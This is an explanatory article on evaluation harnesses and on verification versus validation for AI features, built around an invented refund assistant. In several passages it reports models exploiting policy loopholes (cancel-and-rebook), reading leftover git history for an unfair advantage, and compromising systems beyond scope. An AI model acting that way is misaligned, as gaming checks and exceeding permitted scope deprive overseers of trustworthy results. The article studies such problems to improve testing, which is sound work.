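# Evaluation harnesses for testing AI features before release: verification and validation in practice

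## What are verification, validation and an evaluation harness?

An evaluation harness is software that runs a product through a set of test cases, records what happens, grades the results and reports them. Companies that build products on generative models use harnesses to find out whether a new version is fit to release to customers. Software engineers have long divided that question into two checks, and a product can pass either one and fail the other. Verification checks whether the product meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether it serves its intended use and the needs of its users.

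### The AI feature and its parts

An AI feature is a product function built on a generative model. It takes in the model, the prompt that instructs it, the documents it retrieves, the tools it can call, its settings and the surrounding code. Take an invented example, a customer-support assistant for an online shop. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The assistant looks up the order, reads the shop's refund policy, replies to the customer and, where the policy allows, issues a refund through the shop's payment system. The shop sets three requirements:

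1. The assistant issues no refund above $100 without approval from a member of staff.
2. The policy document supports every statement the assistant makes about policy.
3. Customers find the replies clear and fair.

Only part of this behavior comes from the model. If someone at the shop edits the policy document, the assistant may give different answers even though the model is the same. The agent harness, the software that passes inputs to the model and carries out its tool calls, also makes a large difference. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) collects several comparisons of the same model running in different software. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of 50 coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in the OpenCode harness and 12% in Cursor. Those scores amount to one task and six tasks, and the comparison did not hold computing effort equal.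 A controlled comparison on 169 tasks from another coding test gives firmer support, because one package of changes to the agent harness raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. A model's score in one harness is therefore weak evidence about a feature that runs the same model in different code.

### Verification and validation

The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the best-known statement of the difference between verification and validation in a 1984 article in *IEEE Software*. His question for verification is "Am I building the product right?" and his question for validation is "Am I building the right product?", as quoted in UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010).

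The formal definitions that the slides take from the same article are less memorable and somewhat different. Verification there means determining whether the products of one phase of development fulfill the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation means evaluating the software at the end of development for compliance with the software requirements. IEEE (1986), the engineers' professional body, used the same wording in its standard for verification and validation plans. Neither definition mentions users. By the 1998 edition, the standard required the processes to determine whether the software satisfied "its intended use and user needs", and IEEE (2017) kept that phrase in an edition that covers whole systems and hardware as well as software. Older documents may therefore use "validation" in the earlier sense. For example, a team that tested the finished refund assistant against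 every written requirement on the day before launch would be validating it in the 1986 sense but still verifying it in the later sense.

Pezzè and Young (2008), in the textbook chapter *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, distinguish verification from validation by what each compares. Verification compares two descriptions, such as a program and its specification, while validation compares a description, which may be the running system itself, with what people actually need. They call a system dependable if it is consistent with its specification, and useful if it meets its actual goals. Because people make mistakes when they write specifications, a dependable system may not be useful. They say validation always involves human judgment and leaves room for disagreement, whereas a specification should be precise enough that nobody can dispute whether a given behavior is acceptable. That standard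 is hard to meet when a model generates new output each time.

In its *Outline* (2025) for a future standard on AI testing, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposes a scheme that takes its two central definitions from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for quality management. The standard was still at the outline stage according to NIST's project page, updated in July 2026. The scheme defines how four terms that people often use interchangeably relate to one another.

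| Term | Place in the scheme | Meaning | Example with the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The broad term | Determining whether, or how far, something meets defined criteria, by a documented method | Any of the three checks below |
| Verification | Evaluation with a particular goal | Ensuring that what designers and developers produce meets the requirements they were given (ISO 9000) | Confirming that no refund above $100 went out without approval |
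| Validation | Evaluation with a particular goal | Ensuring that the product meets the requirements for its intended use (ISO 9000) | Finding out whether the shop's customers get their problems settled |
| Testing | One method of evaluation among many | Measuring specified characteristics by a repeatable procedure | Sending 200 prepared messages and counting the correct results |

Testing can thus serve either goal, as can other methods such as user interviews. IEEE uses the terms differently, listing evaluation alongside review, inspection and testing as one of the activities that make up verification and validation. NIST's arrangement is more convenient for AI features because it provides a general word for what a harness does, which can be used before anyone has decided which goal a particular result serves.

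NIST also notes that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organization's own needs. An outside laboratory could verify the $100 limit with only the written requirement and access to the system. It would have to learn who the shop's customers are and what they usually write in about to validate the assistant.

### Which checks on the refund assistant are which

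A program can check the first requirement by comparing the refunds in the shop's database with the approvals on file and listing every refund above $100 that has none. But someone must first decide whether the $100 limit applies to a refund, an order or a customer, because the requirement doesn't make clear whether two $60 refunds on the same order would break it. Pezzè and Young count the search for such ambiguities as part of verification, since it needs only the specification and no knowledge of the users. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, notes that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret edge cases differently, and that writing the test cases forces them to settle the matter.

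Checking the second requirement is also verification. It means seeing whether the policy document supports each statement in the assistant's reply. This takes more reading and judgment than comparing two amounts of money, but it is a comparison of two texts.

The third requirement mentions customers, and comparing documents can't establish what customers find clear. NIST uses user satisfaction as its example of such a goal, and says an organization can either break it down into narrower measures that a machine can check or leave it abstract and survey users. The shop might take the first approach and write a rubric requiring each reply to state the decision in its first two sentences, give the reason for any refusal and explain how to appeal. Grading replies against that rubric is verification, because the rubric has become a specification. Validation is still needed to learn whether customers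 find the passing replies clear and fair, since a refusal can meet every item in the rubric and still seem cold and unjust to the person who receives it.

The first two requirements need verification, but like the third, they also need validation. Suppose most of the shop's refund requests are for coats that cost $150. An assistant that always follows the $100 limit will send most requests to a queue for staff approval, so the shop will gain little from building it. Or suppose the policy document is a year out of date. The assistant can then support every statement from the document and still misinform customers about returns. A check for conformity cannot find either fault, because the first is in the requirement and the second is in the document behind it.

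### The parts of a test

In Anthropic's guide, a task is one test case with defined inputs and success criteria. For the refund assistant, a task might consist of a customer's message asking for $140 back on a broken lamp, a test database that contains the order, and the criterion that no refund goes out until a staff member approves it. Each attempt at the task is a trial. A model can behave differently each time it receives the same message, so a harness will often run several trials of one task.

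A trial's transcript is its full record, including the assistant's messages and tool calls. Its outcome is the state of the environment afterwards. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent that ends its conversation by telling the customer that the flight is booked. The outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The refund assistant could fail in the same way, or it could make a more expensive mistake and write "I have passed your request to a colleague for approval" after $140 has already left the account. A grader who read only that reply would miss the payment and pass the trial.

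A grader scores a trial. It can be code, a person or a language model, which is called a model judge when used this way. One task can have several graders. Anthropic sketches a task much like the shop's, in which a support agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks the outcome (the ticket is resolved and the refund processed) and the transcript (the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and finished within ten turns). A model judge decides whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up. Anthropic uses the example to illustrate the range of graders, and notes that in practice teams grade conversations mostly with model judges because many tasks have more than one correct solution.

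The requirement that a test leave records predates AI. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, gives an international standard's definition of verification as confirmation "through the provision of objective evidence" that a system fulfills its specified requirements. For an AI feature, that evidence is the transcripts and outcomes that the harness stores. Without them, a team has only a percentage and cannot see which refunds were wrong.

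### Evaluation harness, agent harness and benchmark

The word "harness" can now mean two things in the same conversation, and *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) traces how this happened. Programmers first used "test harness" for the scripts and stand-in components that let them run code under controlled conditions and observe it. Machine-learning researchers adapted the term to software that runs a model through standard tasks and measures the results. Later, developers of agents, systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions, began to use "harness" for the layer that makes those actions possible.

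An agent harness runs the loop inside a single task. When the refund assistant looks up an order, reads the result and moves on to the policy document, the agent harness passes each result back to the model and carries out the next call. An evaluation harness runs the loop from one task to the next and collects scores. In Anthropic's definition, it also provides instructions and tools and records every step, so it is at work from the start of a trial, though it does not help decide what the assistant does next. De Macedo's further distinction, that an agent harness acts during the task and an evaluation harness after it, is therefore slightly too simple.

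A check can belong to either the agent harness or the evaluation harness. If the shop's code refuses any payment above $100 that lacks an approval number, that code is part of the agent harness and is released with the feature. If a program searches the test database after each trial for refunds that should not be there, it is a grader and is not released. A team that confuses the two may test an assistant with protections that the released version lacks, or the reverse. Gertler and colleagues cite preliminary experiments by OpenAI on how readily its models would compromise computer systems outside their assigned scope. The measured tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with a production agent harness and system prompt instead of the research setup. That figure is specific to one evaluation, but it is a strong reason to test a feature in the configuration that will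 ship.

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 evaluation harnesses, describes benchmarks as the "what" of evaluation and harnesses as the "how". The benchmark supplies tasks, data, reference answers and scoring metrics, while the harness calls the model, manages computing resources, handles errors and adds up the results. The distinction is less clear in everyday usage, since SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark for coding agents, comes with a program that its makers call a harness. A shop with a refund assistant will find no public benchmark for its own policy, so it has to write its own collection of tasks, usually called a suite. It can still run that suite on someone else's harness, provided the harness calls the whole feature and not just the model.

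### Validation and test validity

Test validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. It is a property of the test, not the product, and NIST lists it separately from validation. In NIST's example, an organization sets out to measure the security of an AI system but tests only the model, so its findings leave out the infrastructure and don't reflect the security of the system. A grader that searches the refund assistant's replies for the words "refund issued" has the same defect. It measures what the assistant writes, so a score of 98% is very little evidence of where the money went. This defect can be fixed by changing the grader, without changing the assistant.

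Zhao and colleagues distinguish validity from whether the software carries out the measurement correctly. Suppose the test copy of the payment system times out in one trial out of ten and the harness counts each timeout as a failure by the assistant. The score will drop even though the tasks are sound and the assistant has not changed. A test without either problem can accurately measure compliance with the $100 limit on every run, but it still doesn't provide evidence that $100 is the right limit for people returning coats.

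## Why is validation different when the output is generated?

Software teams ordinarily write a specification, verify the program against it and then validate the finished product with users. This process assumes that people can define correct behavior before they have seen any, and that a program that handles an input correctly once will do so again. Both assumptions are weak when a model generates the output.

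Suppose a customer writes that an $80 lamp arrived with a cracked base. A conventional returns form would have one correct response, which a tester could write down in advance. The refund assistant could correctly issue the refund at once, offer a replacement or ask for a photograph, and it could word each of these replies in countless ways. It may also reply differently if the tester sends the same message again. No specification can list all the good replies, and a test that stores one of them as the expected answer will reject the rest.

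### The test oracle problem

A test oracle is the part of a test that determines whether a result is correct, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. The problem is older than generative models. Testers of conventional software often lack a strong oracle too, according to the literature review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026).

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the problem is especially acute for agents, because correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued". Each input has a range of acceptable replies, and which replies are acceptable may depend on who is asking. An automatic check has to accept this variation and still catch real faults. In the broken lamp example, searching the reply for the word "refund" is too loose a check, while comparing it with a stored text is too strict.

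Variation between runs also makes a single failure hard to interpret. Conventional programs can vary too, for example when several processes run at once, but Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* that engineers can usually control that variation. If the refund assistant passes a test on Monday and fails it on Tuesday with no change made, the cause may be a real defect, an unlucky sample or something in the test environment. Repeating the task will distinguish a fault that occurs in half the trials from one that occurs in 2% of them, but it won't show whether the replies that passed were good.

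A tester who doesn't know the right answer can sometimes still state how two answers should relate, and checking that relation is called metamorphic testing. If two customers describe the same cracked lamp in different words, the assistant should reach the same decision for both. Ma and colleagues give a similar example for code generation: a model receives 100 differently worded descriptions of the same function and should produce working code for at least 95 of them. Such tests can find inconsistency in the shop's assistant with little effort, but an assistant that wrongly refuses both customers will pass.

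### Three kinds of requirement

The oracle problem affects some requirements much more than others. The shop's three requirements are examples of three kinds: limits that ordinary code can enforce, properties that a grader can check in each reply, and qualities of judgment.

Code can enforce the $100 limit. If the payment function refuses any refund above $100 that lacks an approval number, the limit holds whatever the model writes. A tester can call the function with $99.99, $100.00 and $100.01, with and without a valid approval, and each call has one right result. Ma and colleagues divide an application into the surrounding code, the layer that assembles prompts and the model itself, and conclude that traditional tests still apply directly to the surrounding code. It therefore makes sense to move as many requirements as possible into code. But the check covers only payments that go through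 that function, so a separate tool for issuing gift cards would need its own. The function also can't stop the assistant from telling a customer that a refund is on its way when the code has just refused it.

The policy document must support every statement about policy in each reply. A grader can check individual replies, but the requirement covers every reply the assistant will ever write, and no finite number of checks can establish that they all pass. Verification can instead support a claim about a rate, the share of replies that pass over a stated population of inputs. If *w(x)* is the share of messages of type *x*, and *q(x)* is the chance that a reply to such a message passes, the rate is the sum of *w(x)q(x)* over all types.

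The pass rate depends on the population of messages as well as on the assistant. Suppose 80% of the shop's messages are routine, and 99.5% of the replies to them pass. The other 20% are about engraved gifts, where the policy is complicated and only 90% of replies pass. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 97.6%. If engraved gifts make up half of the messages in January, the rate falls to 94.75% even though nobody has changed the assistant.

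Anthropic reports rates of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's testing. When testers sent single requests that violated the company's usage policy, the model responded harmlessly 99.78% of the time, with a margin of 0.03 percentage points. That rate covers test prompts in six languages, and the rate for English alone was 99.59%. On harmless requests about sensitive topics, the model wrongly refused 0.23% of the time. These rates don't cover long conversations or everyday traffic. NIST warns that people who receive such results need to recognize that the results are probabilistic, and that they hold only for a limited time because a system's surroundings change.

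The shop could revise its requirement so that the policy document must support every policy statement in at least 99% of replies to messages like those from the past three months. A harness can verify that. But if the assistant writes 20,000 replies a month, the new requirement permits up to 200 with an unsupported statement. Choosing 99% therefore already involves some validation, because it depends on whether 200 such replies a month would be acceptable given what the shop and its customers need.

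Verification depends much more on validation when the quality being tested is a matter of judgment, such as clarity or fairness. The shop's rubric requires the decision in the first two sentences because whoever wrote it had decided that customers want the decision before the explanation. A high score means that the replies fit this view of what customers need. If the view is wrong, running more trials will only measure the wrong thing more precisely. The shop therefore has to do some validation before its verification means much, which reverses the usual order. NIST accepts that people cannot make some objectives specific enough to verify.

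### How people revise their criteria while grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners who had built products on language models tried to write criteria for generated output. They received a prompt that told GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. Each participant had up to 40 minutes to assemble a set of automatic checks with EvalGen, a tool that suggested criteria and generated several candidate checks for each, either as code or as instructions for a model judge. Meanwhile, the participant marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks that agreed best with those marks.

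Grading the outputs changed the criteria participants were using to grade them, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants added criteria when they came across a new type of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entities were proper nouns.

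Two participants interpreted even the ban on hashtags differently. One did not want the company Nike extracted from "#Nike" at all, while the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched for the hashtag character and so matched only one participant's grades. A third participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Nine experienced developers working on one small task can't show how common criteria drift is. Their criteria might have settled with another hour of grading, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it. The participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw, so a new model or an edited prompt could start the process again. Shankar and colleagues compare them to teachers who revise a grading rubric as they discover which mistakes students make. Nine sessions can't establish their stronger conclusion, that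 nobody can fully determine the criteria before judging outputs. Still, competent people disagreed with their own earlier grades on a task that looks almost mechanical, and fairness to an unhappy customer is probably no easier to define.

The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns also calls for caution. Graders who add a criterion after finding a new fault are learning what users need, but graders who relax one because the model often breaks it may only have gotten used to the fault. An employee who reads 200 replies that bury the decision in the fourth sentence may stop minding, but each customer reads only one. The shop should therefore ask for evidence from customers before it relaxes a rubric item.

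Later studies found that people's judgments can also change with time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), participants rated research ideas in two waves, and their ratings shifted between the waves. To correct for this, the researchers had participants rate the same control ideas both times, then subtracted each person's change on those ideas from their later ratings of the AI's ideas. The shop could copy the method by mixing a few old replies into every grading session. Without them, a rise in the fairness score might come from the grader becoming more lenient.

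*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) compares users' immediate ratings of a model's responses with ratings they gave an average of 44 hours later. Users gave both ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. Those who changed their trust rating mostly lowered it, and in interviews they described reconsidering a response after they saw how things turned out or consulted other sources. The statistical evidence is thin because trust was the only quality with a significant change (p = 0.045), and a result that close to the 0.05 threshold is more likely to arise by chance when researchers test several qualities. The finding is still plausible for refunds, since a customer may find a reply clear on Monday and change their mind on Friday if the money has not arrived.

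Agreement among graders can also be misleading. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators merged separate criteria into a few broad impressions and relied on surface cues such as an answer's length and number of references. Even when they all gave an answer the same score, they had different reasons. One thought the information was out of date, another that the answer was incomplete, and another that it was off topic. A team that records only scores would count this as perfect agreement, so teams can benefit from asking graders for written reasons. Teams that use model judges have to calibrate them against human grades, so any confusion in those grades carries over to the judges.

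### The flight-booking task

A person who reads a reply may realize that the criterion is wrong, which code that compares an outcome with a stored answer can't do. A well-known example is in τ²-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra in which a model handles simulated customer-service requests. In one task, the model acts as an agent for an airline that doesn't allow changes to basic economy bookings, and a distressed customer with such a booking wants to fly two days later. The benchmark listed refusal as the correct response.

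The policy also allowed every passenger, including those in basic economy, to change cabin. Claude Opus 4.5's solution was to upgrade the customer to a higher cabin, at extra cost, and then change the flights, which the policy permitted for other classes of ticket. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls this a legitimate solution that the benchmark scored as a failure because nobody had anticipated it. Anthropic's guide to evaluations likewise says that the model failed the task as written but found a better solution for the user.

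Anthropic is more cautious in the system card. It reports a second loophole, in which the model canceled a booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". It describes the behavior as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions. When testers reworded the policy to say it aimed to prevent any path to a modification, the model stopped using the loopholes.

The two accounts differ mainly in whose needs they consider. The customer needed another flight. The airline may have wanted to prevent all changes to these tickets, which is often why such tickets are cheap, or it may have been happy to allow changes for anyone who paid for an upgrade. The written policy did not settle the matter. The benchmark's stored answer was refusal, but the model had no access to it. It is fair to call the solution better for the user, but whether it was better overall depends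 on what the airline wanted, which nobody can check because the airline is fictional.

The faulty tasks also hid a difference between models. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected several setup and grading problems, including the loopholes, the scores rose to 87.8% and 77.4%. Anthropic does not say how much of the rise came from fixing the loopholes alone. It had an interest in a higher score for its own model, but other researchers found similar faults in the earlier version of the benchmark. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. *SABER* (2025) reports contradictory booking policies and shopping tasks in which the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" although several are on file. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a later release, includes corrections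 from Anthropic, Amazon and others.

The shop's ambiguous $100 limit leaves a similar loophole, because the refund assistant could split a $140 refund into payments of $100 and $40. The payment code can close this loophole by adding up the refunds on each order.

### Verified or not, valid or not

The two checks can come out in four combinations. The table gives an example of each for the refund assistant.

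| | Serves customers in its intended use | Does not serve them |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the stated requirements** | The assistant keeps to the refund limit, explains its decision and settles the customer's problem. | The shop requires an order number for every request. The assistant always asks for one, and customers who bought as guests have none and give up. |
| **Does not meet them** | The shop limits replies to 80 words. The assistant writes 120 to explain a refusal, and the customer understands it better. | The assistant promises a refund that the policy forbids, and the customer never receives it. |

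When an assistant meets its requirements but fails its customers, the shop needs to change the requirements. Companies have released such products after good test results. When the assistant breaks a requirement and customers are better off, the team should find out why the requirement exists before changing it or the assistant. An 80-word limit may be somebody's guess about what customers like, but the $100 limit protects the shop from fraud, so a customer being happy to receive $300 is not a reason to change it.

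The flight-booking solution could go in any of the four cells. It fails the requirement if judged against the stored answer but meets it if judged against the written policy. In either case, it serves the intended use if the airline was content to sell upgrades, but not if the airline wanted tickets that nobody could change.

A conventional function often belongs in a single cell, but an assistant's conversations will usually fall into all four. Suppose the shop follows up 1,000 conversations and finds that 900 met the requirements and served the customer, 50 only met the requirements, 30 only served the customer and 20 did neither. The harness would report a pass rate of 95%, and a customer survey would show that the assistant served 93%. Although these rates are close, the two measures differ on 80 conversations, which are the most likely to reveal a bad requirement.

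### Should testers drop the two words?

*What if we don't use the words verification and validation?* (2018), a blog post by the software tester EvilTester, argues for dropping both words. The writer keeps forgetting which is which, has sat in meetings where people argued about them, and complains that using them properly depends on everyone having read the same glossary. The post proposes "meets requirements" and "meets needs" instead, but argues that the distinction between requirements and needs can also shift. For example, a viewer needs a clear picture, so a television maker writes "clear picture" into the requirements and then refines it into a resolution and a refresh rate. By then the requirement may describe one person's need and not everyone's.

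The complaint about glossaries is justified. The IEEE's definition of validation changed between 1986 and 1998, and NIST says that people in AI use some key testing terms inconsistently. But the post's replacement sentence removes only the labels and keeps both checks, that a system meets its specified requirements and that it meets the needs of its users and stakeholders.

A team can accept that without losing much. The shop's release report would probably be clearer if it avoided the disputed words and said "no refund above $100 left the test account without approval in 600 trials" and "14 of 20 customers we interviewed understood why we had refused them". But a team that drops the name of a check may drop the check too. This is easy to do with an AI feature, because people can take "it passed the evals" as an answer to both questions.

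### Is the evaluation suite the specification?

A stronger objection is that the evaluation suite is the specification, so a feature that passes it has met every requirement. Many AI features have no other precise statement of what they should do. Anthropic recommends building evaluations to define planned capabilities before an agent has them, and says that product managers and salespeople should contribute tasks. When a team agrees on a task, it also decides what it will accept in an edge case.

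A test suite can't be the whole specification, because audits find that tests often reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of that coding benchmark, chosen from the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, an automated review of another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, flagged 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human reviewers identified 34.1%. Some tests required details that weren't in the instructions, while others checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass.

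The auditors could recognize these faults only because they had some idea of a correct solution independent of the tests. Anthropic's guide describes a similar case, where a grader that expected "96.124991…" rejected "96.12". The model's score on that benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after a researcher fixed this and other problems and ran the model with a less restrictive agent harness.

A suite is also finite. A program that stored good replies to the shop's 200 test messages and answered everything else with nonsense would pass every task. The team should add more tasks, but it can't work out which ones from the suite alone. Someone has to know what customers write in about and what the shop wants to happen.

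It is more accurate to treat the suite as the most precise part of the specification, and to expect some of it to be wrong. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* suggests a useful precaution: asking what justifies each expected answer. Two checks can look identical in code even if one comes from a written specification and the other from a model's guess. If the shop notes beside each task whether the expected answer came from the refund policy, a manager's decision, a customer complaint or a model's suggestion, a tester will know whom to ask when the assistant and the suite disagree.

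## How does a harness run a test, from setup to report?

Zhao and colleagues worked out the stages of a test run from the documentation of 57 open-source harnesses, running parts of the software themselves where the documentation was unclear. They found five:

1. **Provisioning:** installing the harness and giving it access to models and data.
2. **Specification:** defining what to test, on which inputs, and how to judge the results.
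3. **Execution:** running the system on those inputs.
4. **Assessment:** scoring what it did.
5. **Reporting:** presenting the scores to the people who need them.

The broken lamp task goes through all five. A customer asks for a $140 refund, and a staff member must approve any refund before it goes out.

### One refund task, stage by stage

During provisioning, the shop installs the harness and gives it the keys it needs to call the model and the test systems. The shop should not give it the keys to the live payment system. All 57 harnesses let users install from source code, but only 12 offer a ready-made container image. A container packages a program with its own files and settings, separate from the rest of the computer. Most teams that want the harness to run identically on every machine therefore have to build their own container.

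In the specification stage, someone writes the task file. The shop's might look like this:

```yaml
id: refund-lamp-140
expected_answer_from: refund policy, section 3
start:
  clock: 2026-11-16 10:00
  database: lamp_order.sql   # one $140 order, no refunds, no approvals
  policy: refund_policy_2026-11-01.md
message: "Order 5512. My lamp arrived broken and I'd like my $140 back."
limits: {turns: 10, seconds: 60}
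trials: 5
graders:
  - code: no_refund_over_100_without_approval
  - code: approval_request_exists
  - model_judge: policy_supports_every_statement
reference_solution: refund_lamp_140.py
```

The file sets the clock because the right answer may depend on the date. If the policy allows returns for 30 days and the order is from November 2, the assistant should start refusing in December, and a test that uses the real date will then fail a correct assistant. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the term task drift for faults that appear because something outside the task has changed. They audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that coding agents carry out at a command line, and found defects in 28. Twelve had drifted, for example because a software package or a website had changed. People had reviewed the tasks before release, with help from language models,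 so careful review at the start isn't enough.

The reference solution is a script that does the task correctly. Here it looks up the order, files an approval request and sends a prepared reply. If the graders fail it, the fault is in the task, the graders or the environment. Buchanan and colleagues rerun reference solutions to detect drift, because the model-based auditors they tried agreed poorly on which tasks had drifted. The shop should also run a script that does nothing. It passes the first grader because it issues no unapproved refund, and only the second grader fails it.

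The main loop covers the remaining stages:

```text
run = start_run(record_all_versions())

for task in load_tasks("refund-suite"):
    for n in 1 to task.trials:
        env = create_clean_environment(task.start)
        transcript, status = run_feature(env, task.message, task.limits)
        outcome = read_database(env)
        save(run, task, n, transcript, outcome, status)
        destroy(env)

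for trial in saved_trials(run):
    save_scores(trial, grade(trial, trial.task.graders))

report(aggregate(run), compare_with(previous_run))
```

The first loop occurs during execution, when the assistant may ask the customer a question and need a reply. Conversational tests often use a second model to play the customer. Only 18 of the 57 harnesses support this kind of back-and-forth between a system and its surroundings. Most send a batch of inputs and collect the outputs, which would be enough to test the wording of a reply but not a refund that takes several steps.

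The status field records whether the trial finished, ran out of time or crashed. Suppose 90 of 100 trials pass, 4 fail and 6 crash because the test database was down. The pass rate is 90% if the crashes count as failures and 95.7% if the harness drops them. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) counts every failure, whatever its cause, because leaving some out can inflate the score. The shop can follow that rule and report the number of crashes beside the rate.

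Assessment is the second loop. It works from saved transcripts and outcomes, so a team that finds a bug in a grader can fix it and rescore the same trials without rerunning them. The harness then combines the scores. Nearly all the harnesses (96.5%) can compute averages and similar statistics, but only 22.8% can estimate the uncertainty around them. Without that estimate, a team that sees the pass rate rise from 91% to 93% can't tell from the report whether the assistant improved or the difference is due to chance.

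Reporting is the weakest stage. Of the 57 harnesses, 45.6% have an interactive dashboard, the most common reporting feature. Only five (8.8%) can carry out the last line of the loop, which compares a run with earlier ones and sends an alert when quality falls.

These shares describe the whole field, not just the tools a product team would usually consider. About 40% of the harnesses are suites for comparing models on published benchmarks, and another 21% are libraries that compute a single type of metric. Their users need regression alerts less than a team that changes its prompt every week. Ten of the 57 harnesses are full platforms, and each of the 34 techniques that Zhao and colleagues identified is available in at least one of those ten.

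### What to record for a rerun

If the pass rate drops after a release, the team will want to rerun the old version and find out what changed. That requires a record of everything that could have affected the result.

| Record | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, the provider and the date of the run |
| Prompt | The full text that the model received, including inserted policy passages |
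| Tools | The descriptions that the model saw, and the code version of the order lookup and refund functions |
| Settings | Sampling temperature, reasoning effort, limits on turns and time, memory, number of trials running at once |
| Data | The task file, starting database, policy document and clock |
| Graders | The code version and, for a model judge, its own model, prompt and settings |

The record should also include the agent harness's code and, if the team runs its own model-serving software, that software too. Zhao and colleagues cite a report that Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on a trivia benchmark through one serving program and 0.070 through another. The model and the evaluation harness were the same, but the two programs split text into tokens and generated answers in incompatible ways. With only the model's name on record, finding the cause could have taken a long time.

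Some harnesses save much of this automatically. Inspect, an open-source harness, saves the dataset, scoring details, code version and number of tokens used, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* documentation. The institute's *Log Dataframes* page describes how to extract Inspect's logs as tables at four levels: the whole evaluation, each test case, each message and each event. The message and event tables are important for the refund assistant, because a table of final scores won't show whether the assistant requested approval before or after it paid.

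A complete record lets the team run the same test again and compare rates, though it won't make the assistant repeat itself word for word. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the team has only the saved trials, which is another reason to keep them in full.

### Testing the version that ships

Anthropic advises that the agent in the evaluation should work roughly the same way as the one in production. The simplest way to do this is to have the harness call the assistant through the same entry point the shop's website uses, so every trial uses the real prompt assembly, document search, tool code and payment check.

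When a developer proposes a code change, the evaluation runner described in GitLab's *AI Evaluation Guidelines* can start a new copy of the application on a remote machine, run the evaluation against it and print the results in the automated build's log. The guidelines also allow evaluations of a single prompt or tool, which are faster and help developers find the cause of a fault but don't replace a test of the whole application.

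Small differences in the surrounding code can matter because a model receives only what that code passes to it. Gupta and colleagues give the example of an agent harness that shortens a long output and cuts off the error message the model needed. Suppose the shop's live code cuts the policy document after 2,000 words, before the rule on engraved gifts, while a developer's test script passes the whole document. The assistant will answer questions about engraved gifts correctly in the test and guess at them in production.

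Generous test settings have a similar effect. An example in the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* gives an agent up to three attempts to submit a hidden code word. That is reasonable for a puzzle, but a shop that copied the setting to test its refund assistant would measure whether the assistant gets a refund right within three attempts, even though in real use the first attempt moves a customer's money.

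Some differences between the test and the live feature are unavoidable. The test has to use a substitute for the payment system, and the substitute may be more reliable than the real one. If the real system sometimes takes 20 seconds or rejects an expired card, the substitute should too. Otherwise no trial will show whether the assistant tells a customer that a refund went through when the payment system has rejected it. The team should list the remaining differences with the results, since any of them could make the live feature behave differently.

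### Starting each trial clean

Every trial should begin from the same state and leave nothing behind for the next one. Otherwise, its result depends on earlier trials as well as on the assistant. If the first lamp trial leaves an approval number on order 5512, the assistant in the second may find it and refund $140 without asking anyone, and the grader will pass the trial because the number is valid. If the first trial leaves a refund on the order, an assistant that correctly declines to pay twice will fail for not requesting approval.

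In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by examining the git history left over from previous trials. Git records changes to code, so a model could see from the history what had been done in an earlier attempt. Anthropic doesn't report how much this raised the scores.

Other researchers have measured a related leak, in which the history comes with the task. Many coding benchmarks take a real bug from a public project and ask an agent to fix it. If the test container holds the project's full history, it also holds the developers' own fix. Gupta and colleagues compared the public containers of SWE-Bench Pro with copies from which they had removed the later history:

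- Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, a loss of 6.87 points.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.66 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.32.
- Other models stayed level or moved within the noise.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for eight models tested on 300 tasks before and after such a cleanup. None scored higher afterwards, and the largest drop was 8.0 points.

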